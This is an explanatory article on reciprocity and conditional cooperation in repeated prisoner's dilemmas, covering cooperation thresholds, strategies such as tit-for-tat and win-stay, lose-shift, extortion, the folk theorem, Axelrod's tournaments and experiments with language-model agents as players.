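# Reciprocity and conditional cooperation among AI agents in repeated interactions

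## Why repetition makes cooperation possible

Reciprocity means treating others according to how they have behaved. When two agents interact repeatedly, each can make its help depend on the help it has received, which can give even a purely selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Biologists and economists call it direct reciprocity when an agent responds to what the same partner did to it earlier. Conditional cooperation is the broader term for cooperating only if the partner's past behaviour meets some condition.

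*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde's research agenda for systems in which many AI agents meet, gives the example of a supplier who provides reliable service today to keep a valuable buyer. Researchers developed the theory behind such examples to describe people, animals and firms. But its players are idealised, so the mathematics is the same whether a person or a program makes the moves.

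### A single round

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised it in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker added the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners leniency for confessing against the other. Staying silent is cooperation (C) and confessing is defection (D). Each prisoner chooses without knowing the other's choice. Most of this literature uses the following points, with player A's listed first.

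| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the "temptation" of defecting on a cooperator (5), R for the "reward" of mutual cooperation (3), P for the "punishment" of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's" payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play they usually also require R (3) to exceed the average of T and S (2.5), since otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

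If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Neither player needs to predict the other's choice or know the other's payoffs to see that defection is better.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, because a player who switched to cooperation would fall from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could defect and get 5 points instead of 3. When only one player cooperates, that player could defect and get 1 point instead of 0, so those two outcomes are not equilibria either.

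The donation game is a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates gives up c points so that the partner gains a larger number, b. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, as in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026). Theorists like this version because a cooperator gives up the same amount whatever the partner does, so a single ratio, c/b, measures how hard cooperation is. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a cooperator gives up two points against another cooperator but one against a defector. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to get language models to cooperate, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point for each player.

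### Adding a future

Models of repeated interaction usually assume that after each round the same two players meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is five rounds when δ is 0.8 and a hundred when it is 0.99. One can also treat δ as a discount factor on later payoffs, similar to an interest rate, and the mathematics hardly changes. Writers on the subject call δ "the shadow of the future". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some have used it to explain why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

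In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every possible history. There are far too many such plans to study one by one, because each round has four possible outcomes and ten rounds already allow more than a million histories. Most theorists therefore study only memory-one strategies, which depend only on the two moves of the previous round. Such a strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. If each probability is either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible combinations, as *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) points out. With a memory of two rounds, a strategy has to cover 16 outcomes instead of four, and the number of combinations rises to 65,536.

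The table gives the strategies that come up most often. Their definitions follow *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), which collected them from the literature. "Exploited" means the player cooperated and the partner defected, and "exploiter" means the reverse.

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After being the exploiter | After both defected |
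|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | C with a small probability q, otherwise D | C | C with probability q, otherwise D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Forgiver | C | C | D | C | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so players using it can ignore their own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift is named for keeping the same move after earning 5 or 3 and changing it after earning 1 or 0. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for ever. This rule needs only one round of memory because the player never cooperates again after the first defection, so the outcome "both cooperated" cannot come back. Forgiver differs from tit-for-tat only in the last cell. Because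 of that difference, a player using Forgiver against a partner who always defects alternates between retaliating and offering cooperation, and is exploited every second round.

Every strategy in the table except always-defect starts by cooperating and continues to cooperate after mutual cooperation. Two players using any of these six strategies would therefore cooperate in every round, and an observer could not tell the strategies apart until a player made a mistake. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) defines an execution error as a player doing the opposite of what it intended, which happens with some small probability e. If both players use grim trigger, one such error ends cooperation permanently.

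### When cooperation pays

Grim trigger is harsh, but its harshness makes the arithmetic easy. Take a player whose partner uses it, and compare two plans.

If the player always cooperates, it gets 3 points in every round that takes place. Weighting each round by the chance that the game lasts that long gives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If the player defects at once, it gets 5 points in the first round. From then on the partner defects whatever happens, so the best the player can do is to defect too, for 1 point a round. The total is

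5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is worthwhile when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sums by (1 − δ) turns this condition into 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the cooperator expects 15 points and the defector 9. At δ = 0.5, both expect 6. At δ = 0.2, the cooperator expects 3.75 and the defector 5.25.

Waiting before defecting does not change the answer, because the chance of another round is the same in round twenty as in round one, so the player faces the same comparison each time. Grim trigger is thus a best reply to itself whenever δ is at least 1/2, and two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate throughout. The players would also want to carry out the threat. Once either has defected, each expects the other to defect for ever, and defecting is the best reply to that. Game theorists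 call an equilibrium "subgame perfect" if the players' strategies remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach.

With general payoffs, the same steps give δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the donation game this simplifies to δ ≥ c/b: if helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, the chance of another round must be at least one in three. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) finds practically the same bound, δ > c/b, for generous tit-for-tat in a large simulated population, so the threshold does not depend on grim trigger's severity. Tewolde and colleagues prove a broader result using the same kind of strategy as grim trigger. In any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it, the players can sustain the better outcome by threatening to return to the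 equilibrium, provided δ is high enough.

Repetition does not make cooperation inevitable. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every value of δ, because cooperating with someone who will defect regardless only loses points. A result known as a folk theorem shows that, if players give future rounds enough weight, there is an equilibrium for any share of mutually cooperative rounds from none to all. The condition δ ≥ 1/2 shows that two players who have settled on cooperation have no reason to stop, but it doesn't explain how they would start. Much of the interest in tit-for-tat comes from that question, and began when the strategy won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

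### Why a known last round is a problem

The discussion so far assumes that the players never know that a round is the last. Suppose both know the game will run for exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow round ten, so it is a single prisoner's dilemma and both players defect. They know this will happen whatever they do in round nine, so they gain nothing by cooperating then and defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, shows that defecting in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

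The first step of this argument is much stronger than the rest. In the final round, defection is best whatever a player believes about its partner, as Pal and colleagues stress. Every earlier step requires the player to believe that its partner is rational, that the partner believes the same of the player, and so on. A small doubt about any of these can be enough to restore cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues: if a player thinks the other might be using tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end. Critics also find it odd that the argument requires a player to be certain, even after, say, eight rounds of unbroken cooperation, that its partner will defect next.

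People do not behave as the argument predicts. In long games of known length, they play much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. In 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the first such game, which lasted a hundred rounds, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented on a draft of their report that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also distinguished games of fixed length from games with a constant chance of ending, and described grim trigger as an equilibrium of games with a constant chance of ending.

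A more troublesome version of the argument needs no fixed length. If the players share the knowledge of any upper limit on the number of rounds, they can start the induction from that limit, and there always seems to be one. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot sell to the same customer more than a trillion times. The model with a constant δ avoids this problem only because it gives every further round some probability, however tiny, which is strictly false of real shopkeepers. But the induction would require the shopkeeper and the customer to work out the exact day on which their future dealings stop being worth protecting, and to be sure that the other had worked it out too. For most long relationships, a constant δ looks like the less damaging of the two idealisations.

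### Language models as players

In this field, a language-model agent is a large language model that receives the rules and history of a game as text and returns a move. Researchers usually run the model without any memory of earlier rounds, so the prompt (its input text) must include everything it should take into account.

Pal and colleagues used a typical prompt, which describes the model's interaction with another agent over several rounds, lists the points for each pair of choices, and defines the final reward as the sum of all points. The two moves are labeled L and R, and the prompt omits the words "cooperate", "defect" and "prisoner's dilemma" because any of them might lead the model to draw on what it has absorbed from the literature on the game. The prompt then gives both players' choices and scores from the previous round and requests a single letter. During play, the experimenters'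 software reads that letter from each of two models, works out the points, adds the round to the history, and sends both models a longer prompt.

The same prompt can also be used to extract a model's strategy without an opponent. The researchers presented the model with the opening round and each of the four possible previous outcomes, fifty times each, and counted how often it answered L. The five frequencies form a row of the strategy table above, which can be used to calculate how the model would do against any opponent. This calculation assumes that the model's choice depends only on the last round, which may not be true when the model sees ten rounds of history.

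Such details vary between studies and can affect results. In the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, the agents saw the last three rounds, knew that δ was 0.8, and were told to maximise their own total points. An agent could give probabilities for the moves instead of naming one, and the software then drew a move using those probabilities.

In game theory, the payoffs represent everything a player cares about, and the dominance argument depends on that. In all these set-ups, however, a language model's payoffs are numbers in a prompt, and experiments have to test whether it acts as though it wants them. In single rounds, recent models mostly do act that way, and defect.

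AI agents have begun making real deals with each other, though not all of these dealings are repeated games. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, agents built on the company's Claude models traded goods on behalf of 69 employees without human intervention. They closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). But 69 agents form 2,346 possible pairs, so most pairs never traded, and the agents had little opportunity for direct reciprocity.

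Purchasing is a better fit. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a report by the trade-news site PYMNTS, describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts, and a company tends to go back to the same suppliers. Agents can also pay each other, through a service covered in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). The terms of the contract determine whether grim trigger can sustain cooperation between a buying agent and a selling agent or backward induction undermines it. An open-ended supply relationship resembles a game with a high δ, while a contract that ends on a fixed date, with no prospect of renewal, has a last round known to both sides.

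## What the mathematics says about tit-for-tat and its variants

At the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger makes cooperation worthwhile when δ is at least 1/2, because a player who defects once loses all later cooperation. Under tit-for-tat, a defector can win back the partner's cooperation by cooperating once while the partner retaliates. The defector therefore loses less, so δ must be higher to make cooperation worthwhile.

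### The threshold for tit-for-tat

Suppose a player faces tit-for-tat and plans to defect in odd rounds and cooperate in even ones. It gets 5 in the first round. In the second the partner retaliates and the player gets 0 for cooperating. The partner then copies that cooperation in round three, when the player defects for 5 again. The total is

5 + 0 + 5δ² + 0 + 5δ⁴ + … = 5/(1 − δ²).

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperation does at least as well if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, which gives δ ≥ 2/3. With general payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and S is the payoff for cooperating against a defector.

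Constant defection earns the same against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so it no longer beats steady cooperation once δ reaches 1/2. Between 1/2 and 2/3, only the alternating plan does better than cooperating. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points, constant defection 6.5 and alternation 7.8. In the donation game, both thresholds are c/b.

Tit-for-tat's threat is also less credible than grim trigger's. Suppose A has just exploited B and both continue with tit-for-tat. They now take turns exploiting each other, starting with B, who expects 5/(1 − δ²). If B let the defection pass, both would cooperate from then on, and B would expect 3/(1 − δ). These are the same two sums as before, so B prefers to retaliate only if δ is at most 2/3. Above 2/3, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect, because each would rather not carry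 out the retaliation that deters the other.

### Why a partner's responsiveness decides whether cooperation pays

Tit-for-tat is an extreme case of a reactive strategy (p, q), in which a player cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperated and q after the partner defected. Let x1 and x2 be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate in a game with no end. Player 2 cooperates in a share x2 of rounds, and player 1 responds to those with p1 and to the rest with q1, so

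x1 = p1x2 + q1(1 − x2) = q1 + r1x2,

where r1 = p1 − q1 is player 1's degree of reciprocity. In the same way, x2 = q2 + r2x1. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x1 = (q1 + r1q2)/(1 − r1r2).

In the donation game player 1 earns bx2 − cx1 per round, which works out as

π1 = [b(q2 + r2q1) − c(q1 + r1q2)]/(1 − r1r2).

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives a simple rule from this formula. For each additional round in which player 1 cooperates, it loses c points, but player 2 cooperates in r2 more rounds on average, which gives player 1 br2 points. Cooperating more therefore raises player 1's score if r2 is greater than c/b and lowers it if r2 is smaller, whatever player 1's own strategy is.

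If b = 3 and c = 1, the critical value is 1/3. A partner who cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% after defection has r = 0.7. Always cooperating with this partner earns 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 points a round, and always defecting earns 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A more forgiving partner, who still cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation but 70% after defection, has r = 0.2. Always cooperating still earns 1.7, but always defecting now earns 2.1.

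The rule extends to games that may end. Against a reactive partner, a move affects only the partner's next move, which happens with probability δ, so cooperating is the better move if δbr2 > c. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, so the threshold is again δ = c/b.

Both examples compare only the constant strategies, always-cooperate and always-defect, and this is enough to find a best reply. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) considers games, such as the donation game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each player's move. It shows that any opponent of a reactive player earns an average of what the constant strategies would earn, weighted by how often the opponent makes each move. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some constant strategy is always a best reply.

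From this they derive every equilibrium in which both players use the same reactive strategy and the game never ends. In the donation game, players can cooperate throughout in equilibrium if p = 1 and r is at least c/b, and they can defect throughout in equilibrium if q = 0 and r is at most c/b. If r is exactly c/b, game theorists call the strategy an equalizer, because every opponent earns the same payoff against it. The theorem also covers games with more than two possible moves. If players can give up some of their own payoff to harm each other, constant mutual punishment is never an equilibrium of this type, but the option to punish makes the conditions for cooperative equilibria easier to satisfy.

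### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Suppose each player does the opposite of what it intends in 1% of rounds. Tit-for-tat then has p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. When two players use the same reactive strategy, x1 and x2 are equal, and the equation x = q + rx gives

x = q/(1 − r) = q/(1 − p + q).

For tit-for-tat, the long-run cooperation rate is 0.01/0.02, or only one half. The error rate cancels out, so the result is the same even with one mistake in a million.

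A lower error rate only slows the decline. At 1%, a pair that sets out to cooperate is down to about 75% cooperation by round 34 and 57% by round 100. After the first slip, the players take turns exploiting each other, because each copies the other's last move. Another slip either restores mutual cooperation or leaves both players defecting until someone slips again. In the long run, all four outcomes are equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points a round at the standard payoffs instead of 3.

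A little forgiveness restores most of the lost cooperation. With p = 0.99 and q = 1/3, the formula gives 0.333/0.343, or about 97% cooperation. Even q = 0.1 gives 91%.

### How much forgiveness is safe

A player who forgives too readily invites exploitation. Suppose a generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. In the donation game a constant defector earns bq from this player and a constant cooperator earns b − c. Defection doesn't pay as long as bq ≤ b − c, so the greatest safe forgiveness is

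q = 1 − c/b.

The c/b rule gives the same limit, since r = 1 − q here. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player can forgive up to two-thirds of defections.

The standard payoffs again require checking an opponent that alternates between defection and cooperation, as well as one that always defects. If the generous player forgives a defection with probability q, constant defection earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q a round. This is at most 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, if q ≤ 1/2. An alternating opponent gets 5 when it defects, because the generous player has just seen cooperation, and an average of 3q when it cooperates. Its mean payoff of (5 + 3q)/2 is at most 3 only if q ≤ 1/3, so 1/3 is the limit in a game with no end. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the limit drops to 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 1/6 at δ = 0.8. At δ = 2/3 the limit is zero, which allows only plain tit-for-tat.

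When players make errors, there is a reason to set q exactly at the limit. If q is below the limit in a donation game, r is above c/b and the best reply is always to cooperate, even just after the partner has defected by mistake. A generous tit-for-tat player sometimes retaliates at that point and earns less as a result, so the strategy is not quite a best reply to itself. If r equals c/b, all replies earn the same, so the strategy is a best reply to itself. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* identifies generous tit-for-tat as the only equalizer with one round of memory that can sustain cooperation when errors occur at a positive rate. This matters little if errors are very rare, because almost all the cooperative equilibria of the error-free game then survive approximately, meaning that a player could gain only a negligible amount by deviating.

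### Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver

Players can also recover from mistakes without forgiving at random. Suppose two players use win-stay, lose-shift and A defects by accident. A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch to cooperation, two rounds after the accident. With 1% errors, such a pair cooperates about 97% of the time, as often as two generous players with q = 1/3.

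A win-stay, lose-shift player can also exploit an always-cooperator. If it defects by mistake, it gets 5 points, so it keeps defecting until it makes another mistake. A Forgiver player returns to cooperation immediately after the same mistake.

How well Forgiver recovers from errors depends on whether the players take turns or move simultaneously. The two papers that Pal and colleagues cite for the strategy studied games in which players do not move at the same time. If the players take turns and A slips, B retaliates, A sees that both have defected and cooperates, and B follows. If they move simultaneously, B retaliates in the same round in which A goes back to cooperating. A has now been exploited and retaliates, and the two alternate just as tit-for-tat players would. Unlike with tit-for-tat, any second slip ends the alternation, because two Forgiver players always cooperate after mutual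 defection. At a 1% error rate, they spend about half the time in full cooperation and half in alternating exploitation, so they cooperate about 75% of the time.

Both strategies do poorly against always-defect because they cooperate after mutual defection. The win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, and then switches back. Forgiver alternates in the same way. The constant defector gets T and P in turn, which at the standard payoffs averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as it would get by cooperating.

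So 2R = T + P, and both strategies sit exactly on the edge of equilibrium. Any chance that the game will end pushes them off, because the defector gets its 5 first and its 1 afterwards. It expects

5 + δ + 5δ² + δ³ + … = (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²),

and steady cooperation matches this only if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5 + δ, or δ ≥ 1. Pal and colleagues likewise note that Forgiver stops being an equilibrium once the stopping probability is above zero.

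The failure is small. A defector gains 2/(1 + δ) points more than a cooperator over the entire game, or about one point in a game that lasts a hundred rounds on average, where a cooperator earns 300 points on average. The failure also depends on the choice of payoffs. Both strategies are equilibria when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), so cutting T from 5 to 4.5 would make them equilibria for any δ of at least 0.75.

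The table compares the strategies. The two middle columns give the lowest δ at which each strategy is an equilibrium with its own copy if nobody makes mistakes. The last column gives the long-run share of cooperative moves between two copies that move simultaneously.

| Strategy | Lowest δ at payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Lowest δ in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 | Cooperation with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
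| Grim trigger | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 97% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1/2 | 97% |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1/2 | 75% |

Generous tit-for-tat has a 1 in the second column because 1/3 is the limit for q at those payoffs. A generous player can lower q when δ is lower. Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver have no such parameter to adjust, unless players randomise where the definitions specify a deterministic move.

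### What longer memory adds

A player who remembers only the last round cannot tell an isolated slip from a habit. Under tit-for-two-tats, a player defects only after two defections in a row. This forgives isolated slips, but a partner can exploit it by defecting every second round. That partner never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points a round at the standard payoffs.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* works out how lenient such strategies can be when players count how often their partner defected in the last n rounds. In an infinitely repeated donation game, cooperation is an equilibrium if these players always cooperate after no defections and cooperate with probability at most 1 − kc/(nb) after k defections. With b = 3, c = 1 and a memory of two rounds, the limit is 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two. Tit-for-two-tats exceeds the first limit because it always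 cooperates after one defection.

Proving such a result requires ruling out every possible deviation. If a player looks only at its opponent's last n moves, the opponent can do just as well with a deterministic strategy that looks only at its own last n moves, so only those strategies need testing. For two rounds of memory, this leaves 16 deviations, and in the donation game only alternation and constant defection matter. For three rounds there are at most 256, of which five matter.

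LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, prove a more general result. If one player uses a memory-one strategy, then however much of the history the opponent's strategy uses, some memory-one strategy could replace it and give both players the same payoffs. Roughly, the replacement cooperates after each outcome as often as the original did on average after that outcome. William Press and Freeman Dyson had shown this for games without discounting. LaPorte and colleagues extend it to games with discounting (δ below 1), and the replacement works for any payoffs. An agent that reads the whole history therefore can't earn more against a fixed memory-one player than an agent that remembers only the last round could.

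The result does not hold for every restricted set of strategies. LaPorte and colleagues give the example of a player who looks at the partner's last two moves and cooperates with probability 1, 0.85 or 0 after none, one or two defections. In the donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, two such players earn 2 points each per round. No other strategy based on the partner's last two moves earns more against this one, so a researcher who considered only those strategies would think it stable. But an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting receives cooperation in 85% of rounds and cooperates in half of them, so it earns 3 × 0.85 − 0.5 = 2.05 points per round. Alternating earns more because 0.85 is just above 5/6, the highest probability at which it would gain no advantage.

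When c/b is small enough, cooperative equilibria take up more of the strategy space than defecting ones, and their relative share grows with memory length. But a player with more memory, and so more strategies to choose from, does not necessarily do better than one with less. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) compared learners who could use memory-one, reactive or unconditional strategies in the donation game, and found that the smaller strategy sets can dominate the larger ones.

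### Partners and rivals

A partner strategy fully cooperates with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. In a game with no end, tit-for-tat is a partner strategy, and so is generous tit-for-tat if it doesn't forgive defection too often. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent, and the simplest example is always-defect.

The players' payoffs differ only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects, and in each such round the defector earns T − S, or 5 points, more. Player 1's average lead is therefore 5(x2 − x1), where x1 and x2 are the players' cooperation rates, so whoever cooperates less comes out ahead. If player 1 is a reactive player who never cooperates after a defection, then q = 0 and x1 = p1x2, so x1 can never exceed x2. This makes every reactive strategy with q = 0 a rival in an infinitely repeated game. Tit-for-tat, which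 also has p = 1, is both a partner and a rival, but its users never come out ahead because the two cooperation rates are equal.

If δ is below 1, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner has to open with cooperation, but a rival must never be the first to cooperate, because the game might end before it could get even. Two rivals therefore never begin to cooperate. A tit-for-tat player can end a game behind, but by at most 5 points, however long the game lasts.

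### Extortion

In 2012, Press and Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, a family of memory-one strategies that let a player fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the opponent does. The name comes from a determinant in the payoff calculation that becomes zero. Extortionate versions guarantee the player a larger share than the opponent of any gains over the mutual-defection payoff.

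The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows how this works. Let player 1 cooperate with probability 5/7 after cooperation and never after defection. Then x1 = (5/7)x2, and the payoffs per round are

π1 = 3x2 − x1 = (16/7)x2 and π2 = 3x1 − x2 = (8/7)x2.

Player 1 gets twice as much as player 2 at every value of x2. Player 2 can refuse to cooperate, but it would only lose points by doing so, because player 1's degree of reciprocity is 5/7, well above c/b. Its best reply is always to cooperate, which earns it 8/7, or about 1.14, while player 1, the extortioner, gets 2.29. Under mutual cooperation each would get 2. Player 2 cannot do better by using a longer memory, as the result of LaPorte and colleagues shows.

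The argument assumes that player 2 adapts and player 1 does not. If both use the extortionate strategy, each must cooperate 5/7 as often as the other, which is possible only if neither cooperates at all, and both get nothing. If player 2 instead holds to a partner strategy, player 1 earns more by giving up extortion. Against generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, extortion earns player 1 about 1.45 points a round, twice player 2's 0.73, but cooperating would earn it 2.

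Generous tit-for-tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, but it takes the larger loss itself when cooperation fails. In the same example, for every point by which the opponent falls short of the cooperative payoff of 2, the generous player falls short by 7/3 points. Players who use it can therefore lose every individual match and still give their opponents a reason to cooperate.

### The folk theorem and the choice of equilibrium

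Two players might settle on any of these strategies, and the folk theorem shows that there are many other possibilities. If a pattern of moves gives each player an average payoff above P, the payoff for mutual defection, then some equilibrium produces the same averages when δ is close enough to 1. The players keep to the pattern because, as with grim trigger, deviating would lead to permanent defection.

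The pattern can be unfair. Suppose A and B repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds, then A defects while B cooperates. A averages 3.67 points a round and B averages 2, but if B defects in any round, it gets only 1 point in every later round. At the standard payoffs, this is an equilibrium for any δ of 0.75 or more, and so is the same cycle with the roles reversed.

The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't predict it. Raising δ doesn't narrow the set of equilibria, and Wolfe and Plotkin point out that the set grows as the game gets longer. An equilibrium also doesn't guide a player who is unsure which one the other has in mind. If A expects the pattern that favours A and B expects the pattern that favours B, both defect in the third round, and each then thinks the other has broken an agreement.

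Predicting an outcome requires knowing how the players choose and revise their strategies. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, a population of self-interested learners ended in constant defection when all learned at the same speed, and close to generous tit-for-tat when their speeds varied enough. The payoffs and available strategies were the same both times.

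## How the strategies fare in tournaments and simulated populations

Researchers have used both tournaments and simulated populations to look for good strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the two methods often favour different ones. In a tournament, every entrant fixes a strategy beforehand, so the result depends only on which strategies are entered. In a simulated population, agents drop strategies that score badly, so the mix of opponents changes over time. The players in this section are short programs or sets of probabilities, except in one experiment with people.

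### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's first tournament drew 14 programs. Each played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, at the standard payoffs. A match lasted 200 rounds, according to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021). Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again, and it won.

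A known match length gives players a reason to defect near the end, so Axelrod withheld it in his second tournament. He drew five match lengths in advance, using a continuation probability of 0.99654, and used the same five for every pair. That probability gives a median length of 200 rounds, but the five he drew averaged only 151.

Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its partner, so it can't finish a match ahead. It won because the programs that beat it did badly against each other. Suppose tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect play 200 rounds against one another and against their own copies. Always-defect beats each of the others by 204 points to 199, but it earns only 200 against its copy, for a total of 608. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each earn 600 against the other and 600 against their own copy, which brings each total to 1,399.

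If always-cooperate replaces grim trigger, tit-for-tat still scores 1,399, but always-defect scores 1,000 points against always-cooperate and wins the tournament with 1,404.

### Why the result depends on who enters

Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to outscore its partner, and it is simple. For decades, it was hard to check how far those lessons extend beyond his field of entrants, because the program that ran the tournaments is lost. The Fortran code of the second tournament's entries survives, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got that code running again in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Because some entries choose moves at random, the researchers repeated the tournament 25,000 times.

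Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions of Axelrod's tournament, and Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in the original, won 31%. Their average scores were 2.878 and 2.861 points a round. Tit-for-tat was therefore more likely to win the original tournament, but Borufsen's program could easily have won with different random draws. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, with extra rules for escaping from alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile, and defects if so.

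The mix of programs in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat. Players cooperated in 75% of moves, and many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or cooperate with it because they knew it had won the first tournament. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a large share of the new programs would have beaten tit-for-tat in the first tournament, but in the second they had to play each other.

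Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a library of 209 others to the original 63 programs. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the possible tournaments with one newcomer, 61% with three and 75% with four. The original programs still made up more than nine-tenths of each field, which makes these results less impressive. When all 272 strategies competed, tit-for-tat finished outside the top 16. Researchers had trained eleven of those 16 with optimisation algorithms, and these eleven did well partly by exploiting weak opponents. Borufsen's program came 16th, the best of the original entries.

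Errors also changed the rankings. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves in the original field, cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The new winner cooperated in 61% of moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. The test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have made their programs more forgiving if the rules had mentioned errors.

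A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, with 2.834 points a round, in a tournament that combined Axelrod's entries with a later collection containing zero-determinant strategies. Tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking, and the extortionate ones did not dominate.

### Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

A tournament counts every entrant once, however badly it does. In an evolutionary simulation, agents copy strategies that score well, or those strategies leave more offspring. A strategy "invades" if it starts rare and spreads. Always-defect may score well at first by exploiting unconditional cooperators, but its score falls as they disappear.

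Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran such simulations in 1992 with reactive strategies, the (p, q) pairs of the previous section. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's summary, the populations usually ended in constant defection. Occasionally tit-for-tat spread among the defectors and then gave way to generous tit-for-tat, which kept the defectors from coming back. The generous players forgave about a third of defections, which is the most a strategy can safely forgive at the standard payoffs.

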